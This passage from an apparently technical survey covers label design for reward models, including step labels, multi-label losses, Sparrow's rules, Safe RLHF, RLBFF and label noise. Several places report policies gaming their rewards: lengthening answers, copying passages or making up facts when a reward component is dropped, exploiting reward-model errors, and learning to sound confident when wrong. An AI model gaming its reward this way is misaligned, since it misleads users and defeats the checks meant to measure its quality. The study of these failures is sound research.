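where $\phi$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ depends only on the size of $k$. The true difference affects which item people choose but has no effect on how strongly they say they prefer it. Stated strength is therefore pure noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and "strongly" (2 points) and "somewhat" (1 point) are equally common on both sides. A simple vote has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. The graded score has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.55, so the signal is smaller relative to the noise, and the program needs about 12% more answers for the same reliability. With five levels of strength, the figure can reach about 59%,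 even if stronger answers are never more common than weaker ones.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. People probably say "strongly" more often when the difference is large, in which case the strengths carry information that a vote discards. The conclusion also depends on the program. A program that fitted Xu and colleagues' model to the data, instead of adding up points, would ignore the strengths automatically, so collecting them would not make its results worse.

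Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings from the website MovieLens. They turned each user's ratings into comparisons and used 70% of them to predict which film the remaining users had rated higher. Counting wins predicted this better than adding up the differences in stars. But the test scored only the direction of each held-out preference, which is what a count of wins measures, so it favoured the coarse method.

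For single-segment ratings, the lesson is mainly about processing, since fine grades can do harm if a program treats every step on the scale as equally meaningful. Designers who are unsure how many grades they need can collect extra ones and merge them later, whereas they can't split a binary label. Collecting more grades takes more annotator effort and may make the labels less consistent.

### Three labels for steps of reasoning

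The best-known dataset with a middle label is PRM800K, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled individual steps in mathematical solutions written by a language model based on GPT-4. A reward model trained on such labels is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model learns only whether the final answer is right. PRM800K influenced much of the later work on labelling reasoning.

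Annotators marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous). A neutral step might be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that was technically valid. Annotators stopped labelling a solution at its first mistake. This kept the work close to that of judging the solution as a whole, because showing that a solution is wrong already requires finding a mistake.

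The neutral label let the researchers wait until they used the reward model to decide whether a neutral step counted as positive or negative. Neutral steps stay in the data, whereas a "not sure" button usually removes a case. The choice can have a large effect because a solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. Suppose the model gives each of ten steps a 0.7 chance of "positive", 0.2 of "neutral" and 0.1 of "negative". If neutral counts as correct, the solution scores $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If it counts as incorrect, the score is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$, and a shorter solution with similar steps would score much higher.

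The finished dataset held 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the researchers picked solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model scored highly. The robots that asked people about the most successful-looking images used a similar strategy, also to find false successes. In a smaller simulation, each label on a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

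To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and used each model to select one. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

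This comparison was not entirely fair because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The researchers therefore used the large process reward model to label solutions in place of human annotators, and trained smaller models on identical solutions. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size. An earlier study by other researchers had found little difference on grade-school problems, perhaps because the problems were easier and the study used less human feedback.

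Most of the benefit comes from locating the first mistake, because the annotator's "negative" label then identifies the step where the solution went wrong. The experiments did not compare three labels with two, so they don't show how much the neutral option contributed. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model, so the language model had no chance to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

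Later work has gone in two directions. One is to define the middle grade more tightly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic reasoning data from several fields, sorts steps into GOOD, OK and BAD. An OK step is correct and easy to verify but adds little, for example because it repeats earlier information. The OK grade therefore marks steps of little use rather than doubtful ones. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as BAD, so a reward model trained on these labels may learn to penalise steps that are correct but hard to verify.

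The other approach is to return to two labels and let software assign them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to output one of two words for each step. It is trained on synthetic chains of logic in which the validity of every step is known. The model scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of all the step scores. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 then scores 0.95 instead of 0.60, so long solutions are no longer at a disadvantage.

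Developers often estimate a step's value from what happens afterwards when no rule can check it. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the first step of an attempt counts as positive if its estimated value is at least 0.5, and later steps usually have to pass a threshold for relative progress. The threshold recreates the forced choice in software, because steps just above and just below it get opposite labels. The researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%.

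A reward model trained on automatic labels still makes errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself learned, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors, and proposes replacing it with programmed checks where the task allows them. When an agent searches the web or uses tools, however, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

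The clarity of the question may matter more than the number of grades. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and then answers questions. The researchers labelled 50 runs themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. In a separate check against a stronger model, agreement varied widely by type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which made up only a tenth of the sample. Reasoning steps had to provide "new useful information", a phrase that leaves a lot open to interpretation. Adding an "okay" grade would not clarify the phrase, and it would create a second boundary as vague as the first.

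## Several labels on one answer

Multi-label annotation splits "Is this answer good?" into narrower questions, such as "Is it correct?", "Is it complete?" and "Is it safe?". This can help an annotator who is unsure what "good" means, whereas adding another grade to the scale doesn't. The designers then have to combine the answers into a single reward.

### One loss for each question

A typical multi-label reward model is one network with a separate output for each question. For answer $x$ and question $k$, the logistic function turns the network's score into a probability $p_k$ that an annotator would say "yes". The loss adds up the cross-entropies:

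$$L = -\sum_{k} m_k \big[\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k) \,\big]$$

The label $y_k$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the annotator answered question $k$ and 0 if they left it blank, so missing labels don't affect training.

Suppose the network predicts 0.9 for "correct", 0.8 for "complete" and 0.3 for "safe". The annotator marks the answer correct but incomplete and skips the safety question. The loss is $0.105 + 1.609 \approx 1.71$. Recording the blank as a "no" would add 0.36 to the loss and train the network to rate the answer as less safe, although nobody had judged its safety.

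Masking works well when annotators skip questions at random. If they skip the safety question whenever an answer is obviously harmless, the safety output trains only on doubtful answers and may predict poorly on ordinary ones.

The outputs share most of the network, so labels for one question can improve predictions for another. But a question with many labels contributes more to the total loss than one with few, so designers may need to give more weight to the loss on important questions that have few labels.

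### Combining the predictions

The table compares two answers under four combination rules. The weighted average gives correctness a weight of 0.6, completeness 0.3 and safety 0.1.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct), P(complete), P(safe) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.95 |
| Weighted average | 0.810 | 0.695 |
| Equal average | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Product | 0.216 | 0.399 |
| Lowest probability | 0.300 | 0.600 |

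The weighted average ranks answer A, which is probably unsafe, above B, while the other three rules rank B higher. The small weight on safety matters more here than the choice between adding and multiplying, since an average with equal weights also ranks B higher.

Adding and multiplying probabilities can rank two answers differently, even with equal weights. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than three probabilities of 0.6 (0.63 against 0.60) but a much lower product (0.08 against 0.22). An average lets strength on one question make up for failure on another, while a single probability near zero brings the whole product close to zero.

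The rule also affects what the policy learns to improve. Increasing answer A's probability of being safe by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the weighted average, while the same increase in its probability of being correct adds 0.06. Under the product rule, the safety increase adds 0.072 and the correctness increase adds 0.024.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the answers are "yes" only if the questions are independent. If two questions always get the same answer and each has a probability of 0.7, the chance of two "yes" answers is 0.7, but the product is 0.49. An average also gives near-duplicate questions too much influence, because it counts each one separately. The lowest probability doesn't change when someone adds a duplicate, but it depends only on the lowest-scoring question.

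Designers can also let the user decide how much each quality counts. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes methods that include the desired scores for several qualities in the language model's input, so a user can change the balance without retraining the model.

### Sparrow's rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and was trained with 23 rules. One rule told it not to offer financial advice, and another told it not to claim to have feelings. A paid annotator received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The form had five options, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" answers and merged the other four options into "break" and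 "follow". They collected 14,576 such conversations.

Most conversations had labels for only a few of the rules. The researchers put the text of the rule into the reward model's input instead of giving each rule its own output. Given a conversation and one rule, the model predicted "yes" or "no" for whether Sparrow had followed the rule. If nobody had checked a rule for a conversation, that pair produced no training example.

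To test whether narrow questions help, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had other annotators judge them against each specific harm rule and against one general rule about harmful statements. Two people answered each question. The researchers merged the specific answers into one label for whether Sparrow had broken any of these rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.53 on the merged label and 0.37 on the general question, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement was still low on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

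The specific rules also helped the reward model. When predicting whether Sparrow had broken any rule, the model that checked one rule at a time scored a random violation above a random non-violation 85% of the time, against 77% for a general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Part of this advantage may come from the models' design. The rule model could apply its earlier language training to the wording of each rule, whereas the general classifier had a new output layer and was not given the rules.

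Sparrow combined rule scores with a preference score, which estimated how much people would like an answer, in two ways. To choose among finished answers, it multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule had been followed. During reinforcement learning, it averaged the rule scores and added the preference score. If 22 rules have a probability of 1 and the last has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.96. The product is 0.01, but the geometric mean takes its 23rd root, which is 0.82, so an answer with a very high preference score could still win despite a clear violation.

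The training procedure also divided each rule's scores by their standard deviation before averaging, which changes how much each rule counts. If violations are predicted perfectly, the scores for a rule that the chatbot breaks 1% of the time have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a violation lowers the rescaled score by about 10 points. For a rule that it breaks half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a violation lowers the rescaled score by 2 points. Rare violations therefore count for more, even though nobody judged them to be worse.

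The finished chatbot, Sparrow, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which annotators tried to make it do so. Training on preferences alone had made answers more popular but increased violations, and adding the rule scores reduced violations. Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the annotators' well-being. They also suspect that web searches turned up convincing support for some forbidden answers.

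### Harm categories and a separate safety model

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides harm into 14 categories, including privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. More than 70 annotators read questions designed to provoke bad behaviour and answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They marked every category that applied, and an answer counted as safe only if none did. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 sets of labels on 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. Annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe 81.68% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance.

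The categories overlap. For example, the correlation between "hate speech" and "discrimination" was 0.408. An answer that insults an ethnic group may get both labels, while instructions for making a weapon may get only one. The insult would then score as twice as harmful as the instructions if the 14 labels were averaged, but equally harmful if only the highest label were used.

Ji and colleagues tested both rules by training 14 classifiers and measuring harm by either the average or the highest of their probabilities. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting models' answers to Alpaca-7B's. It also includes a model trained on comparisons that combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one judgement, and a model trained with Safe RLHF, a method that scores the two separately.

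| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score and average of 14 classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Helpfulness score and highest of 14 classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| One mixed judgement | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |

Taking the highest probability worked better than taking the average, which fits Ji and colleagues' explanation that the number of categories is a poor measure of severity. But the single mixed judgement did better on harmlessness than either set of classifiers. Splitting a question into 14 parts doesn't help much if the combined score doesn't distinguish slightly harmful answers from very harmful ones.

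Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, address this by combining binary labels with comparisons. One model learns helpfulness from comparisons. A second, the cost model, learns harmfulness from both kinds of data. (Cosner and colleagues had trained a robot's safety model from binary critiques in 2022.) For a pair in which answer $w$ is more harmful than answer $l$, the cost model's loss is

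$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C_w - C_l\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C_w\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C_l\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is the predicted cost, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The remaining terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

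If two harmful answers have costs of 2 and 1, the comparison term is 0.31 and the two label terms add up to 0.44. If the costs were −1 and −2, the comparison term would still be 0.31, but the label terms would add up to 3.44. The comparison only teaches the model which answer is worse, so the model needs the labels to learn that both are unacceptable.

The policy then trains to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit:

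$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The designers choose $d$, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. In practice the program maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$, raising the penalty $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the cost falls below. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, the very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable penalty.

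After three rounds of training, annotators flagged 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. This drop doesn't measure the benefit of separate questions, because each round also brought new labels and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Annotator agreement is more direct evidence of that benefit. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but only 61.65% when giving one overall preference. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

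Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, so with $d = 0$ a policy could satisfy the constraint while giving a very harmful answer one time in ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit.

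Later methods keep the separate scores but use them differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the separate labels to answers about images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

### Labels on parts of an answer

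A long answer can be correct in one sentence and wrong in the next. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to highlight errors in answers that a language model had written from supplied passages. They trained a reward model for each of three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | What the reward model scores | Weight |
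|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | each part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | each sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | the whole answer | 0.3 |

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the researchers converted the highlights into yes-or-no labels. During policy training, each sentence earned +1 if the factuality model predicted no error and −1 if it predicted one. The relevance model scored parts of sentences in the same way.

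Annotators did not check the facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left out the factuality loss for those sentences. As a result, the factuality model learned little about irrelevant sentences but still scored them whenever the policy produced them.

The highlighting took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers to the question. The model trained on these comparisons picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of test pairs, while the missing-information model picked the more complete answer in 70.9%. Wu and colleagues think this supports their view that overall quality is harder to judge consistently than a specific kind of error.

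In human evaluations, the policy trained on the three error types made fewer errors of each type than the policy trained on comparisons. The difference in overall quality was smaller. Annotators preferred the first policy's answer on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the second's on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Adding up rewards over sentences also affects answer length. The factuality model passed 81.6% of the trained policy's sentences, so each additional sentence added an average of about $0.5 \times (0.816 - 0.184) \approx 0.32$ to the factuality reward. The policy could therefore increase its reward by writing more, as long as the additional text was relevant. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, less complete and less factual.

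A second experiment isolates the benefit of showing where a problem occurs. The researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model, to produce less toxic text, using a scoring system based on millions of human labels. One version received a score for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence equal to the fall in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to the first version's score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. The most toxic of four outputs scored 0.130 on average with the single score and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Both versions used the same kind of label, so the improvement must come from better credit assignment rather than from using more kinds of label.

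### Ratings of several attributes

For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors rated chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The instructions defined every grade of every attribute and included annotated examples. The researchers chose these attributes because models trained on an earlier dataset sometimes gave answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. The dataset contains 37,120 answers with ratings from 0 to 4. It remains in use, for example in *ORBIT* (2026), a study of how to control several qualities of a model's output at once.

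A higher rating is usually better for correctness, but the best verbosity rating depends on the task. A verbosity rating of 4 may be too high for a simple question and right for a detailed report. *ORBIT* aimed for low verbosity in its tests. The ratings don't provide a direction or a target, so designers who include such an attribute in a reward have to choose one.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) collected new ratings of the same five attributes and reported how closely each one followed overall helpfulness:

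| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, first dataset | Correlation with helpfulness, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that the correctness ratings account for about 89% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings. An answer's helpfulness may depend mostly on whether it is correct. The ratings may also show a halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression of an answer influences every rating. A confident, well-organised answer could then get high marks for correctness from someone who hasn't checked the facts.

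The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To test them, designers could give the helpfulness question to one group of annotators and the correctness question to another. The correlation would then fall sharply if it came from individual annotators' impressions, but would mostly remain if the two qualities are really linked. This test wouldn't detect a halo effect that all annotators share, such as a common tendency to trust confident writing.

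*HelpSteer2* interprets the lower correlation for verbosity as a sign that length had less influence on annotators' judgements of helpfulness. But the prompts were also shorter, averaging 712 characters in the second dataset and 2,491 in the first, so longer answers may have been less useful for the new prompts.

Closely correlated attributes also affect the reward. If designers average helpfulness and correctness, they mostly count the same thing twice. (Other researchers later added comparisons to *HelpSteer2*, which made it possible to test ratings against comparisons on the same answers.)

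### Turning written critiques into yes-or-no labels

Annotators using a fixed form judge every answer on the same qualities, even though readability matters for code and may not matter for a one-word reply. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators decide what to comment on. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, extracts yes-or-no labels from the written critiques, each for a principle such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability".

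The researchers started with 40,821 prompts from an existing dataset. Each prompt had two answers, and up to three people had written a paragraph about each answer. The conversion worked as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the principles that each written critique mentioned. For each one, it first quoted the supporting words from the critique and then recorded whether the answer met the principle: yes, no or partially.
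2. A program checked that the quoted words plausibly came from the critique. This removed 2.2% of the principles.
3. The researchers removed "helpfulness", because it described the whole answer rather than one aspect of it.
4. They removed the 13.8% of labels marked "partially", since annotators may mean different things by that word.
5. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. A language model turned each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two principles counted as similar if their lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

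The last step was by far the strictest, reducing about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or about 33,000 after combining those that matched across annotators. These covered 1,414 different wordings, and 64.6% of the labels were "yes". As the researchers describe it, the filter compares the names of the principles, so annotators whose principles matched raised the same topic but may not have reached the same verdict.

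Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels against the written critiques, and a majority of them agreed with the label in 88.9% of cases. Their agreement with one another was moderate (0.447 after correction for chance), so people sometimes read the same critique differently. The check didn't test whether the annotators were right about the answer.

The reward model takes a conversation and a principle, then predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is the log-odds of "yes", as with ordinary good-or-bad labels. Wang and colleagues trained a fast version that predicts one word and a slower version that writes out its reasoning first. As a baseline, they trained a fast model on people's comparisons of the same answers. The table shows accuracy on three tests of picking the better of two answers.

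| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons, fast | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Trained on principles, fast | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Trained on principles, with reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The reasoning version had the highest score on the JudgeBench leaderboard in September 2025. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness. PrincipleBench contains 487 pairs in which human annotators agreed that one answer met a principle and the other did not.

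The two fast models give the fairest comparison, but the principle-based model still had an advantage because the researchers chose which principle it applied to each category of test question. Some choices were odd, such as "ethical compliance" for reasoning questions in JudgeBench, which suggests they may have chosen it for its score rather than its meaning. When the principle-based model used "accuracy of information" for every question, it scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still beat the model trained on comparisons, but its lead on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0.

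The strictness of the last filter also mattered. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 increased the number of labels from 33,000 to 95,000, but the fast model's JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 11,000 labels and gave a score of 73.7%. Discarding topics that only one annotator raised therefore helped up to a point, even though it removed most of the data.

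Wang and colleagues then used the reasoning version to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers without knowing the principle, and the reward model scored them on the principle attached to that prompt. Other language models judged the results on three tests of general quality:

| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.57 |
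| Trained with the comparison-based reward model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.38 |
| Trained with the principle-based reward model | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.33 |

These scores were close to those of two larger or more expensive models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50.0 on Arena Hard and 71.64 on WildBench, and DeepSeek R1 scored 57.4 and 64.24. But the principle-based reward model reasoned before scoring and the comparison-based one did not, so some of the improvement between the two trained policies may come from the reasoning. Using the fast principle-based model as the reward also raised a different language model's Arena Hard score from 5.7 to 11.9.

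RLBFF doesn't need an explicit formula for combining principles, because each prompt uses one at a time. But over many prompts, the policy learns most from the principles that appear most often, so a principle's frequency acts as its weight. Words such as "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" dominate the list because annotators mention them often. A serious but rare problem may get little weight, and the last filter removes it if only one annotator noticed it.

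### Criteria written in advance

The alternative is to write the criteria first and then have people or models check each answer against them, as Sparrow's researchers did. *RewardAnything* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. According to Wang and colleagues, Yu's team compiled 200 criteria by hand, covering content, structure, logic, tone and style, but four language models supplied the labels, using five grades instead of yes or no.

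The labels in PrincipleBench come from the underlying dataset's human annotators, who answered fixed questions about each response, such as whether it contained incorrect information, left out key information or repeated itself. Wang and colleagues kept a label only when all three annotators agreed. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out disputed cases, so a reward model will probably be less accurate on ordinary answers than on the benchmark.

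A model can judge correctness well but apply other criteria poorly. The version of Wang and colleagues' model that reasons in writing did best on the two correctness tests but scored nearly eight points below the fast version on PrincipleBench. *RewardAnything*'s model scored 73.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and programming makes reasoning models focus too much on correctness, even when the question is about clarity or repetition. Before using such a model as a reward, designers should therefore check it against human labels for each criterion separately.

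### Qualities missing from the form

Narrow questions miss problems that the people who wrote them did not think of. When annotators tried to get harmful statements of any kind from Sparrow's starting model, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms involving misinformation or dangerous information that none of the specific rules covered. A general question can catch such cases, although annotators agree less about the answer.

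Wu and colleagues trained policies with one quality missing from the reward. Without the relevance model, answers became about 76% longer because the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made up facts. These failures were hard to detect from the remaining scores, because completeness rose sharply in the first case and relevance rose in the second.

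A common precaution is to collect an overall judgement as well as the narrow ones. Sparrow's training used people's preferences alongside the 23 rules, so a quality the rules didn't list could still affect the reward if annotators noticed it. The policy can still exploit gaps in the narrow labels if the overall score has a small weight, or if annotators tend to miss the problem when they judge the answer as a whole.

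Some problems appear only across many answers. If a chatbot rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, each answer can still comply with a rule against stereotypes. In tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the chatbot's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that it always follows the stereotype. To find this kind of problem, annotators would have to label a collection of answers together.

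## Wrong and conflicting labels, and how to reduce them

Two people may label the same chatbot answer differently because one of them misclicked, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things from a chatbot. Only some of these conflicts involve an error, and a remedy that works for one cause can fail for another.

### Where conflicting labels come from

Suppose annotators mark a chatbot's answers to medical questions "good" or "bad".

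| Source | Example | If the same person labels the answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | clicks "good" instead of "bad" | usually corrects it |
| Fatigue | stops checking doses after three hours | usually corrects it after a rest |
| Unclear instructions | isn't sure whether a rude but correct answer is "good" | may switch from one reading to the other |
| Drifting standard | gets stricter after seeing many good answers | the label depends on the time of day |
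| Different threshold | accepts an answer that a colleague finds slightly too vague | same label |
| Lack of expertise | doesn't know that two drugs interact | same label |
| Difference of values | wants frank advice where a colleague wants caution | same label |

When labelers recheck their own labels, they catch careless mistakes but not those caused by a lack of knowledge. An expert can correct mistakes of that kind, such as a missed drug interaction, but can't settle disagreements about how frank a doctor should be.

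The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds culture and the design of the labelling form to the list of influences. It also describes two errors that many annotators share: they tend to overrate long answers and may prefer an answer that is fluent but wrong.

Estimates of label noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer as noisy, compared with 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, two large sets of comparisons. Any such estimate depends on the standard researchers check the labels against. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand against the task's programmed reward, and the people contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one dataset and 55% on another. The paper treats this as noise, but someone guessing at random would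 contradict the reward only half the time, so people may have been judging something other than what the reward measures.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is to show an annotator some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first label. If random slips flip each label with probability $e$, the two labels match with probability

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An annotator who repeats their own label 68% of the time would have a slip rate of 20%. Someone who misunderstands the subject can repeat the same wrong labels 100% of the time, so this check doesn't detect their errors.

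To compare two annotators, researchers start with percentage agreement. Suppose A and B label the same 100 answers:

| | B says "good" | B says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "good" | 50 | 10 |
| A says "bad" | 20 | 20 |

They agree on 70 answers. But A says "good" 60% of the time and B 70%, so they would often agree even if neither read the answers. The expected agreement by chance is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement $A$ exceeds the chance agreement $C$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

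$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same fraction but computes chance agreement from all annotators' labels pooled. Here 65% of all labels are "good", which makes chance agreement 0.545 and alpha about 0.34. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

These coefficients are hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on 82% of items. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are truly good, but only 0.25 if 95% are. A low kappa on a dataset of mostly good answers may therefore reflect the mix of answers more than the quality of the labels.

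Annotators can also agree on wrong labels. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer on a yes-or-no task agree perfectly. Difficult items commonly lead different people to make the same mistake. In one project that Passonneau or Carpenter worked on, annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. Passonneau and Carpenter also criticise the usual practice of measuring agreement on a sample and then giving each remaining item to a single annotator. Few teams check that the sample resembles the rest.

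### What flipped labels do to the reward

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator's considered label for some behaviour is "good". Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a label meant as "good" goes into the dataset as "bad", and $\rho_-$ the chance of the opposite error. The share of recorded "good" labels is then

$$p' = (1-\rho_+)\,p + \rho_-\,(1-p)$$

With a 20% chance of a flip in both directions, a true 0.9 appears as $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

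| True probability of "good" | 20% of labels flip, both ways | 30% of "good" labels flip, no "bad" ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Both kinds of flip keep the three behaviours in the same order, as happens whenever the flip rates are the same for every item and add up to less than 1 (below 50% each, if the rates are equal). But flips shrink the differences between behaviours. With a 20% flip rate in each direction, the differences fall to 60% of their true size, so telling two middling behaviours apart takes about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels.

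In the right-hand column, behaviour that 60% of careful labels would approve is approved by fewer than half of the recorded labels. If the reward is the average label, coded as +1 and −1, it changes from positive to negative, which can also affect how long an agent's episodes last. For a yes-or-no decision, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that such flips only move the best cut-off. Here, designers would call behaviour good when the predicted share of approving labels exceeds 0.35 instead of 0.5.

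The order of two answers can change when the flip rate depends on the item. Suppose a plain, correct answer has a true probability of 0.8 of being labeled "good", and 10% of its labels flip either way, so its observed probability is 0.74. A confident, wrong answer has a true probability of 0.2, but annotators who can't spot the error label it "good" in 70% of the cases where a careful label would be "bad", and make the opposite error 5% of the time. Its observed probability is $0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.75$. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the wrong answer, and a policy trained on its scores learns to sound confident. More labels from the same annotators make the estimates more precise but don't correct the order.

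### Instructions, test items and votes

Clearer instructions prevent errors that later calculation can't correct. The best evidence that they help comes from Sparrow, whose annotators agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged harm in general. Practice may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged whether single sentences in a chatbot's answers were accurate. Individual labels were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool of workers had more experience. Some of that gain could come from changes in who took part.

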